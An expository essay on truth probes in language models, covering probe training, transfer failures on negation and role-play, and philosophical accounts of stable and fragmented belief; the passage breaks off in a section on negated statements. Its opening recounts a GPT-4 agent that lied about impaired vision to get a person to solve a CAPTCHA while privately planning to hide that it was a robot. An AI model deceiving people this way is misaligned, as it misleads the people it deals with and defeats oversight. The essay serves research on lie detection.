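# Truth probes across contexts as a test of stable belief in language models

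## How truth probes work and what a failed transfer can mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates, from a language model's internal computations, whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output is weak evidence of what it treats as true. A model may output a falsehood because it lacks better information, or despite internally representing the claim as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent running on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's private notes contained the plan to hide that it was a robot. A reliable probe would detect this kind of mismatch between a model's output and its internal state even without such notes.

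However, probes often fail outside the context they were trained in. A probe that separates true from false sentences about cities almost perfectly may label the negated versions of those sentences backwards, and other probes fail on harder tasks, in conversations or in role-play. Some people take these failures as a sign that language models have no stable beliefs for a probe to find. Whether that follows depends on how a probe's score is computed.

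### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

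An activation is the vector at a given layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 320 activations. Information flows only forward through the text, so only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Most truth probes therefore use the activation at that token, which is usually the full stop. When Marks and Tegmark looked at the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with sentences ending in "China" in one cluster whether they were true or false.

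Neuroscientists apply essentially the same method to brain scans. Keller and Eisenmann point out that each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a researcher can record every number inside a language model exactly. The difficulties with truth probes therefore come almost entirely from interpreting the measurements.

### Training a probe

Training starts from sentences with known truth values. Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They run each sentence through the model, record the activation at the final token, and hold back 30% of the sentences for testing. They then subtract the average activation μ from each activation h and look for a vector of weights w that makes the following formula fit the labels:

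p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w · (h − μ) multiplies each number in the centred activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero becomes 0.5, a large positive sum comes close to 1 and a large negative sum comes close to 0. In this case, training adjusts the weights in 1,000 small steps so that p rises for true sentences and falls for false ones. The direction of the trained w in activation space is the truth direction for that layer.

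A probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training sentences can fit almost any labelling of those sentences, including a random one, so only its scores on the held-back sentences show whether it works.

A simpler method needs no fitting at all. It takes the mean activation of the true sentences and subtracts the mean activation of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer the difference of means. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated property, such as topic, along another that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression, the method in the first formula, will tilt its direction to reduce topic's effect on the classification. This improves accuracy on that dataset but moves the probe's direction away from the one along which the model encodes truth. The difference of means does not tilt this way. In their experiments,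 the two methods transferred about equally well in larger models, but shifting activations along the difference of means usually changed the models' true-or-false answers more.

Both methods find whatever separates one set of sentences from the other, without access to truth itself. If the true sentences in the training data are also the more likely ones, for example, likelihood will contribute to the direction. A property that accompanies truth in this way is a confound.

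### Measuring transfer

A transfer test applies a trained probe to another kind of text without retraining it. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 4, 2 and 1, and two false ones score 3 and 0. The true statement scores higher in four of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising or lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change it. This is useful because chat formatting can shift a probe's scores in this way, as Sturgeon, Africa and Black note in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

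A probe whose scores are unrelated to truth ranks about half of the pairs of true and false statements correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.1 means that the false statement scores higher in nine pairs out of ten, which would not happen with an uninformative probe on a large test set. In such a case the activations do carry information about truth, but the probe has the wrong sign. Multiplying every score by −1 turns the 0.1 into 0.9. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on classifying tumours, states the general rule that reversing the sign of any predictor's scores turns its AUROC into one minus itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a truth probe that was trained on one special kind of lying and had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other true and false statements. By contrast, an AUROC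 of 0.47 on a small test set may be noise.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows how a complete reversal can arise. The first number represents whether the sentence is true, and the second represents how closely its city and country are associated in ordinary text. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these two properties explain what they saw in real models. In affirmative sentences the two agree, since Paris and France are closely associated and the sentence that links them is true. Adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves the association unchanged. Similarly, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to sentences about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones.

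| Sentence | Activation (truth, association) | Score with probe (2, 6) | Score with probe (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

A researcher who trains only on affirmative sentences subtracts (−1, −3), the point for falsehoods, from (1, 3), the point for truths, and gets the direction (2, 6). Logistic regression would find the same direction. The probe separates affirmative truths from affirmative falsehoods perfectly. But it gives a negated truth a score of 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16 and a negated falsehood a score of 2 × (−1) + 6 × 3 = +16, so its AUROC on negated sentences is 0. It also makes these errors with extreme confidence, since σ(−16) gives the negated truth a probability of about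 one in nine million of being true.

If the researcher trains the probe on both kinds together, the true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). The association cancels out, and the probe classifies every sentence correctly.

Transfer depends on how widely the sentences spread along the association axis. If we replace 3 with a, the affirmative probe becomes (2, 2a) and gives a negated truth the score 2 − 2a². The transfer score is 1 when a is below 1, 0.5 when a is exactly 1 because all negated sentences tie at zero, and 0 when a is above 1 because their ranking is fully reversed. The truth coordinate is the same in all three cases.

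### Stable encoding and stable verdict

In the toy model, a single truth axis served both kinds of sentence. A real model might lack such an axis, in which case we need to distinguish an unstable encoding from an unstable verdict. A model has a *stable encoding* if it represents truth in the same way, for example along the same direction, in every context. It has a *stable verdict* if it treats the same proposition as true, or as false, in every context that brings no new evidence. Ordinary talk of belief is about verdicts. If a person's brain recorded the location of Paris in one pattern at work and another at home, but they gave the same answers and booked the same trains in both places, nobody would say that their belief had changed. Some philosophers, including Herrmann and Levinstein, also require that one method of decoding belief work across subject domains.

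A model can change how it encodes truth between contexts without changing which statements it judges true. For example, the toy model could have a third axis that its later layers use in conversations, with truths at (0, 0, 1) and falsehoods at (0, 0, −1). The probe, now (2, 0, 0), would give every statement in a conversation a score of zero, so its AUROC would be 0.5 even though the model's verdicts had stayed the same.

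In simple networks, the hidden activations can provably change without changing the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study a network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden activation, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output exactly the same, because the two changes cancel. When they let a network's weights drift among such equivalent settings, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network still computed the same function. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set.

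However, these networks changed their weights, whereas a language model uses the same weights in every context, so its later layers must handle every encoding that the earlier ones produce. The theorem shows what is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens in language models. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For each statement, they instructed a model to support it or to refute it, then subtracted the activation for the false completion from the activation for the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two difference vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and became more closely aligned in the middle layers, though the angle between them never reached zero. The angles are a rough guide because the vectors may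 partly reflect the instruction to support or refute, but they suggest that a direction can change while the weights stay fixed.

When a truth probe fails to transfer, the direction it learned in one context no longer separates true statements from false ones in another. This is evidence that the probe has not found a stable encoding of truth. The model may still judge every statement the same way but encode those judgments differently, so any conclusion about its beliefs needs further evidence.

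### Absent belief, poor probe or context-bound belief

The broadest explanation for a failed transfer is that the model has no belief about the statements in the new context. In that case, no probe should work there at any layer or token, even one trained on statements from that context. The model should also answer questions about these statements at chance level and draw no consistent inferences from them. A successful probe trained in the new context is therefore strong evidence against this explanation. Poulis and colleagues found such a case with sentences stating how many of the listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. If a probe trained in the new context also fails, the result is harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that a model could encode truth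 nonlinearly or spread it over several tokens, where a linear probe at the final token would miss it, and they did not compare their probes with the models' answers.

A probe may also score low because the text is less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small models to pool the results of several scientific studies, a task where the best score any probe could reach can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's R², the share of variation it accounts for, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the range between what simple features of the input predict and the best possible score was 78% on the original data and 82% on the new data. The drop in R² therefore came from less informative data, not a worse representation. When a truth probe does badly on obscure or ambiguous statements, its score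 likewise needs to be compared with the best score those statements allow.

If a transfer fails because the probe is poor, a better probe should work on the same model and context. Different training data may be enough, as in the toy example. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all of their domains, and it performed well on every dataset, including those where narrower probes had failed. A different layer may also be enough. In Poulis and colleagues' model, a probe trained on affirmative sentences reverses on negations in layers 4 to 10 but transfers well in the middle layers. A third option is to read from another token, given what Marks and Tegmark saw over the last word. A new probe that works in both contexts also shows that the model has a direction they share.

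The probe is not always the cause of a failed transfer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the probe. They applied the same procedure to a series of Llama models of increasing capability and found consistent truth directions in the more capable ones. When a procedure succeeds in a strong model but fails in a weak one, the weak model may have no common truth direction for any procedure to find.

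A context-bound belief is a state that guides inference and behaviour as belief does, but only within certain contexts. If a model has one, the old probe should fail, a new probe trained inside the context should work, and the new probe's readings should match the model's statements and inferences there. The third prediction is the most important test, because a new probe can work even when the model's beliefs have changed. For example, if the toy model places truths at (−1, 0) and falsehoods at (1, 0) in some context, a probe trained there on the real truth values learns the direction (−2, 0) and reaches an AUROC of 1. This would happen whether the model now took every truth for a falsehood or kept its verdicts and changed only the sign of the encoding, so we need to examine its behaviour to tell which occurred. Garg gives further reasons for caution about high scores: a flexible probe can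 learn the task by itself, probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, and a model need not use the information that a probe can extract.

Sturgeon and colleagues come close to the full test. They compared ordinary models with versions that further training had made broadly misaligned. In one large model, this training had turned the truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58), so they trained a new probe for each altered model. They then inserted a claim into the model's own turn, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. A claim that the new probe marks as true, and that the model defends and reasons from, is a good candidate for belief. For characters induced only by a prompt, they kept the original probe, reasoning that the weights had not changed. But Adarsh and colleagues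 found that the truth direction can differ between contexts even when the weights are fixed, so a test for context-bound belief should retrain the probe for prompted characters too.

### When a changed reading is no failure

A model should sometimes change its verdict because the context contains new evidence. Suppose a message in the prompt moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The statement "The meeting is on Tuesday" was true before the message and is false after it. A researcher who keeps the old labels will record a reversal, even though the probe has tracked the model correctly. Correcting the labels restores the score without retraining the probe. In practice, a model's verdict and the way it encodes truth may change together. Adarsh and colleagues found that passages contradicting a model's stored knowledge rotated the truth vectors more than passages agreeing with it.

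A probe may also track what a character would say. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told Google's Gemma 3 27B model that it was "opposite day" and to answer accordingly. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the readings of a simple factuality probe also reversed. The obvious explanation is that the model was following an instruction, although a context-bound belief would also predict this agreement between probe and output. Lampinen and colleagues likewise attribute the shifts they saw in longer conversations to role-play rather than changed belief.

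A truth probe may detect whether the current speaker is truthful as well as whether a statement is true. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes small models trained on arithmetic answers from simulated agents. Linear probes for truthfulness did better on unfamiliar operations when the models' training text contained a truthful persona, a type of speaker whose answers are reliably true.

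Testing a model after it leaves a role can't distinguish performance from a context-bound belief, because both would end with the role. The useful test is to give the model, while it is still in the role, a task that depends on whether the claim is true and not on keeping up the performance. An actor whose character insists that the ship's water is poisoned will still drink from the bottle in the wings, whereas someone who believed it would not. The follow-up questions that Sturgeon and colleagues ask are only a partial test, because a thorough performer would also draw the inferences the character would.

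## Whether belief must stay the same across contexts

A language model playing a role might reason from a false claim even where the performance doesn't call for it, then stop when the role ends. Whether it ever believed the claim depends partly on what belief requires. If a belief can be limited to one context, the model may have believed the claim while the role lasted, but not if a belief has to hold in every context. Philosophers have long debated this question about people, and their answers affect how much we can conclude when a truth probe fails to transfer between contexts.

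### Four standards for belief in a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right on statements the model should know. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. However, testing accuracy requires statements with settled answers, which makes it hard to exclude confounds such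 as whether a statement is easy to verify online.

Coherence requires decoded beliefs to be consistent. A model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should strongly disbelieve the negation, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the decoded belief. Coherence also requires the same decoding to work on logical combinations, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

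Use means that the model relies on the representation as a belief to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches its advice to the newspaper, this is evidence of use. Such tests are harder when the model's aims are unclear, because honest and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently.

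Uniformity is the standard that bears most directly on transfer. It requires one decoding method to work across subject domains, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. At the extreme, a single direction at one layer would represent truth for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between that and having no consistent direction even within a narrow topic. They count it as a different decoding scheme if a model stores truth along the same dimension everywhere but reverses the sign for some topics.

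However, they defend uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. A uniform representation would let researchers find out what a model believes about questions whose answers they do not know, whereas a highly non-uniform one would be hard to extract or work with. They allow that a model could track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They also acknowledge that uniformity goes against the spirit of theories on which belief needs no internal representation.

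Whether a model represents truth uniformly also depends on the methods available to decode it. Herrmann and Levinstein note that, in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, probes worked better at later layers as sentences became logically more complex. If researchers could predict the right layer from a sentence's structure, one method would work throughout, even though the model represented the truth of different sentences at different layers. Similarly, if a model reversed its truth direction exactly when a sentence contained "not", a probe with the rule "change the sign after 'not'" would decode both kinds of sentence. Discovering this rule would make the model more uniform relative to our methods without changing anything inside it. But a rule that needed fresh truth labels for every new context would not help, because it could only decode what researchers already knew.

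Uniformity concerns subject matter, so it hardly applies to a probe that works on isolated sentences about cities but fails on the same sentences late in a conversation. That case falls under stability over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave open. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to survive new information within a conversation. But they point out that many more philosophers accept constraints on beliefs at a single time than constraints across times.

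### Arguments for constant belief

People often rely on a claim in one situation and not in another. A philosopher who thinks belief stays constant across contexts needs another name for the attitude that varies. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls it acceptance. A person accepts a proposition in a context when they take it as given in deciding what to do there. In his example, someone planning building work takes the highest cost estimate as given when deciding whether they can afford the whole project, but would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual cost. Their belief about the likely cost is the same in both cases. Bratman also distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition or pretence.

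On this view, a person who relies on a claim to make decisions in only one context accepts it there but need not believe it. Acceptance still differs from having no attitude to the claim, because it affects what the person does. To apply the distinction to a language model, researchers would need a way to find the belief that stays constant across contexts, just as a bet would reveal the planner's real estimate. If the model's answers depended on context however researchers asked, they would have no constant belief to contrast with acceptance.

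As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, Donald Davidson held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent system. An isolated "belief" that did not cohere with the rest would not really be a belief. For example, if someone agrees that Paris is in France but denies that it is in Europe, and has no idea what a city or a country is, it is unclear what they believe about Paris.

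Davidson's condition would rule out a "belief" that consists of one sentence repeated in one setting. For example, a model that insists the Earth is flat while playing a role, but draws no conclusions about ships, horizons or maps, would not believe it even within the role. However, the condition applies to the contents of beliefs, and a model could encode a coherent set of contents in several ways. The condition also may not exclude someone with two large sets of beliefs, each coherent on its own, that guide behaviour in different settings.

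Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory gives "stable" a precise meaning. On this theory, a rational person believes X when the probability they give to X stays high whatever they learn, so long as it is compatible with what they already believe:

P(X | Y) > r for every Y compatible with the person's beliefs

Here r is a threshold of at least 1/2, and Y must have a probability above zero. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that her keys are in a chest and 30% sure that they are in her coat. If she considers only these two possibilities, her probability for the chest is stable, because the only thing she could learn that is compatible with the keys being in the chest is that they are there. But suppose the chest has ten drawers, each with a 7% chance of holding the keys, and she considers each drawer separately. If she then finds nine of them empty, her probability for the chest falls to 0.07 / (0.07 +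 0.30), or about 0.19. At this finer level of detail, she does not count as believing that the keys are in the chest.

Leitgeb's stability is resistance to new information and has nothing to do with how a brain or a model encodes the belief. On his theory, belief also depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, which may vary with context. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high probability. Even if Leitgeb is right, his theory gives no reason to expect a probe trained in one context to work in another.

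### Fragmented belief

The best-known case against constant belief comes from David Lewis, who described his own mistaken picture of Princeton in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented, and wrote that his total body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

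Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, sets out the behaviour that would support this description. When someone asks Lewis which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs would not predict Lewis's behaviour. In each place, Lewis acts like someone with a consistent map rather than choosing directions at random, but the maps disagree. Egan therefore adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's comparison of belief to an atlas, from which a person selects different maps for different purposes. Formally, a fragmented believer has a set of pairs, each consisting of an ordinary belief state and the circumstances in which it guides behaviour.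 These belief states can have much in common. For example, both of Lewis's maps included his belief that the street and the tracks were parallel.

A belief held in only one context is therefore a claim that appears on some of a person's maps but not on others. Lewis pointed confidently, and in the same direction each time he was in the same place, whereas someone with no belief about the direction of Nassau Street would hesitate or ask a passer-by.

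Egan also distinguishes ignorance from failing to use what one knows. When a power cut turns off his television, a man goes upstairs to check his email on his computer instead. He slaps his forehead when it doesn't turn on. He already knew that computers need electricity and only needed a reminder. Researchers can use the same distinction with language models. If a model fails to use a fact in some context, they can mention the topic without supplying the fact. If the model then uses the fact correctly, it already had the information. If it does so only after being given the fact, it may have been ignorant.

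Dividing a person's beliefs by situation is sometimes not enough. Egan adapts Robert Stalnaker's example of an expert chess player who can't put strategy into words. The player sits in a common room making excellent moves while giving sincere but terrible advice to people at other boards. He does both in the same place at the same time, so we have to assign different belief states to different kinds of behaviour. A language model might similarly write code that relies on one claim while stating the opposite in the accompanying explanation.

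Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the idea into a table. Each row pairs an "elicitation condition", a choice the person might face, with the information they can immediately use when facing it. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but, when working with a sketch artist, confidently describes a fat man without a beard. They compare this witness with a second one who picks out men without beards but describes a man with one.

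| Condition | Witness 1 | Witness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the culprit from a line-up | Bearded | Not bearded |
| Describing the culprit for a sketch | Not bearded | Bearded |

If we described the first witness as uncertain, we would wrongly expect her to hesitate. We could instead call her confused, or say she believes both things, but those descriptions fit the second witness equally well, and he or she behaves differently. Only a description that includes the conditions distinguishes the two. Averaging over contexts leaves those conditions out, so a language model that asserts a claim in half of the contexts and denies it in the other half could look uncertain even if it is confident in every one.

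One might reply that beliefs change very quickly, so that the witness acquires a new belief whenever someone asks her a question. Elga and Rayo discuss this reply using the example of Jack, who can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but can't produce her name from the number. If he only comes to believe that she lives in 23-H when someone mentions her, something already in his mind must explain why the answer comes so easily. A defender can call this a memory that had not yet become a belief, but must then specify which memories Jack can recall under which conditions, which is the same information that the table contains.

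They think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief to a fragmented person when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour that people would normally expect of someone with that belief. A person therefore doesn't necessarily believe everything that appears in some row. A model that gives the right answer to only one unusual prompt would have access to the information under that prompt, but probably wouldn't meet this standard. If no condition gave the model access to the information, nothing in the table would support ascribing the belief.

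Fragmented beliefs can still explain rational choices. If a person in condition c has the probabilities P_c on that row of the table, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility according to P_c:

EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(s) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) adds the requirement that "obvious" logical information becomes available to a person as their attention shifts. Each fragment therefore needs some internal order.

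Fragmentation may even have advantages. Egan argues that if some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them separate from the rest can stop their errors from spreading through inference. So a belief that is confined to one context is not necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Belief relative to the possibilities in play

Clarke argues in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* that what a person believes can change with context even if their underlying state of mind does not. On his account, a context is the set of possibilities the person takes seriously, and believing a claim in that context means ruling out every possibility in the set in which the claim is false. The underlying state is an ordering of possibilities that determines what the person would rule out in each context.

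Clarke discusses a similar suggestion by Robert Nozick. A man takes for granted that a new colleague is harmless. When he needs someone to look after his young child for two weeks, he no longer rules out that the colleague is dangerous, although he has learned nothing new. In the first context he believes that the colleague is harmless, and in the second he has only some degree of confidence. Someone who had never had the belief would have left open the possibility of danger from the start.

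Several philosophers have assumed that a good theory of belief must make belief independent of context. Clarke suspects that they want to avoid a theory on which belief comes and goes "willy-nilly". On his own theory, a change of context affects belief only if it changes which possibilities the believer takes seriously. A model's belief should therefore stay the same when a researcher merely rewords a statement, but it may change if the researcher asks, "Could this be a trick question?" The theory becomes more contentious when it extends to degrees of belief. In *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013), Clarke argues that to believe something is to be completely certain of it, and that certainty depends on the possibilities one takes seriously. Keefe argues in *Belief, certainty and vagueness* (2025) that this kind of context-dependence isn't viable.

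### In-between belief

Sometimes the best answer to whether a person believes something is neither yes nor no. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and reason in certain ways. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with this belief, so he calls hers an in-between case.

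He compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can fairly call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. To describe it carefully, he would say when it is likely to crash. Similarly, "She believes in equality" is a fair answer if we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, but it would mislead a black student who is deciding whether to take her class.

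Other philosophers insist on a definite answer. Some say that Juliet believes what she sincerely argues and that her reactions are only habits. Others say that her reactions reveal what she believes. Still others say that her belief shifts back and forth, or that she believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. But these four answers don't lead to different predictions unless someone adds when she will act as she argues and when she won't.

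Schwitzgebel would also count a belief that appeared in only one context as an in-between case, different from having no belief because some of the dispositions would be present. Egan and Schwitzgebel may therefore disagree about whether to call it a belief but agree on recording a model's statements, inferences and actions in each kind of context.

### From failed transfer to unstable belief

We can now reconstruct the argument that a failed transfer shows that a model has no stable belief:

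1. A probe separates true statements from false ones in context A but not in context B.
2. In context A, the probe responds to the model's code for truth and to nothing else.
3. So the model does not use that code in context B.
4. A model has the same beliefs in two contexts only if it uses the same code for truth in both.
5. So the model does not have the same beliefs in A and B.
6. Context B brings no new evidence, and beliefs that change without new evidence are not stable.
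7. So the model has no stable beliefs about these statements.

Premise 2 is false if the probe relies partly on a confound, and premise 6 is false if the new context contains relevant information. Even when both are true, the argument also needs premise 4, that having one belief is the same as having one code.

None of the arguments for constant belief supports this premise. Bratman's concerns what people take for granted, Davidson's concerns coherence among the contents of beliefs, and Leitgeb's concerns probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity comes closest, but they defend it as useful and accept that a model could track truth without it. Elga and Rayo imagine a cantina full of different alien species and say that two of the aliens could possess the same information relative to the same condition even if their minds worked in radically different ways. If two creatures can share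 information without sharing a code, then presumably one model can keep its information while its code changes.

The best defence of premise 4 is that beliefs have to combine. Suppose a model has already learned that Paris is in France, and then learns in a conversation that a meeting is in Paris. If it encoded the truth of these two claims so differently that no later layer could use them together, it could not infer that the meeting is in France. Its knowledge would be fragmented because of the different encodings.

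This supports the weaker premise that a model has the same beliefs in two contexts only if its later computations can use both codes for the same purposes. A failed transfer doesn't test whether they can, because it shows only that one fixed probe can't read both codes. If the model concludes that the meeting is in France, its later layers can evidently read both codes even though the probe can't. If the model fails to draw that conclusion, the failed inference is better evidence of fragmentation than the failed transfer.

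Some people draw the stronger conclusion that the model has no beliefs at all. This requires the further premise that a state must be stable across contexts to count as a belief. Anyone who accepts Lewis's account of his own mistake has to reject that premise.

### What a universal truth direction requires

The claim that a model has a universal truth direction is a claim about geometry. It means that there is a direction w such that, in every context c, true statements score higher along w than false ones:

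there is a w such that, for every c, w · h(true) > w · h(false)

A weaker claim reverses the order, so that each context may have its own direction:

for every c, there is a w_c such that w_c · h(true) > w_c · h(false)

A failed transfer shows that the direction found in one context is not universal. It does not refute either claim, because a different direction might work in both contexts, as (2, 0) did in the earlier toy example. To argue against a universal direction, researchers need to train a probe on many contexts together and show that no single direction separates truth from falsehood in all of them. To argue for one, they need to show that it also works in contexts they left out of training.

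Neither claim depends on premise 4. A model could have a common direction even if belief did not require one, and it could have stable beliefs without a common direction. The premise matters only when someone treats the absence of a common direction as evidence against stable belief.

The usual test of a universal direction assumes that the model's verdicts stay the same across contexts. Researchers keep the same labels in every context, so a direction that follows the model's verdicts perfectly will appear to fail wherever those verdicts change. The assumption is reasonable for isolated sentences about well-known cities, but much less safe for a long conversation or a role, where the model's verdicts are often what researchers are trying to determine.

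A universal direction, one that ranks true statements above false ones in every context, can still fail as a universal truth detector. Suppose true and false statements score 5 and 3 in one context, and 2 and 0 in another. No single cut-off works for both contexts, because false statements in the first score higher than true statements in the second.

### Keeping fragments testable

If belief can vary with context, it may seem that no result could count against a claim about what a model believes, because a researcher could explain any contradiction by saying that the model had changed fragments. Egan takes this danger seriously. He points out that if we can divide beliefs as finely as we like, we can "explain" any behaviour, and the explanation adds nothing to a list of what the person does.

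Suppose researchers ask a model about one claim in ten ways in ordinary conversation and in ten ways in a role, and it answers yes or no each time. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. If the researchers say beforehand that the model has one fragment for conversation and one for the role, only four of these sets fit their hypothesis, because all the answers within a fragment must be the same. Even allowing for some random errors, almost any set of answers would refute it. But if they can draw the boundary after seeing the answers, two fragments fit every possible result, because they can put the prompts that got a "yes" in one fragment and the rest in the other.

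Elga and Rayo propose drawing the boundaries so that the conditions in the table are fine enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. These requirements conflict, so researchers have to judge the balance. A fragment for "conversations in which the user is hostile" could be informative, but one for a single exact wording of a question would not be.

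Egan notes that other philosophers require the fragments to correspond in some meaningful way to the mind's actual structure. Truth probes could help check this in a language model. If the model's answers and its truth direction change at the same boundary, the two findings support each other. A change in the truth direction alone would not be enough. Egan leaves open which constraints are best and calls the question urgent.

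He also argues that a good account should specify what evidence each fragment responds to. If every fragment took in all new information, they would become more alike, and it would be hard to explain how they became different. To test whether fragments respond to different evidence, researchers could correct a claim while a model is in a role, then ask about it outside the role in the same conversation. If two fragments are involved, the correction may affect the answers in only one setting, and the researchers should say in advance which one.

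## Negated statements

A model that takes "Paris is in France" to be true should take "Paris is not in France" to be false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that two of the first truth probes didn't follow this pattern. One classified ordinary sentences well but usually did worse than chance on negated ones. Other researchers have since traced the failure to the training sentences, the choice of layer and the language models themselves.

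Because a sentence and its negation express different propositions, this failure concerns the standard of coherence. It doesn't directly show whether a model treats the same proposition consistently as true or false across contexts. A model that treated both sentences about Paris as true would resemble a person who accepts a contradiction, or one who agrees with anything that mentions Paris and France together.

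### Two early truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced their probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They ran 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions through Facebook's language model OPT-6.7B, and trained a small neural network on the activations. The network had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so it could learn more complicated boundaries than a single direction allows, and it output a number between 0 and 1. To check whether the probe had found something common to all six subjects, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. The probe did well, but almost all of the statements were affirmative.

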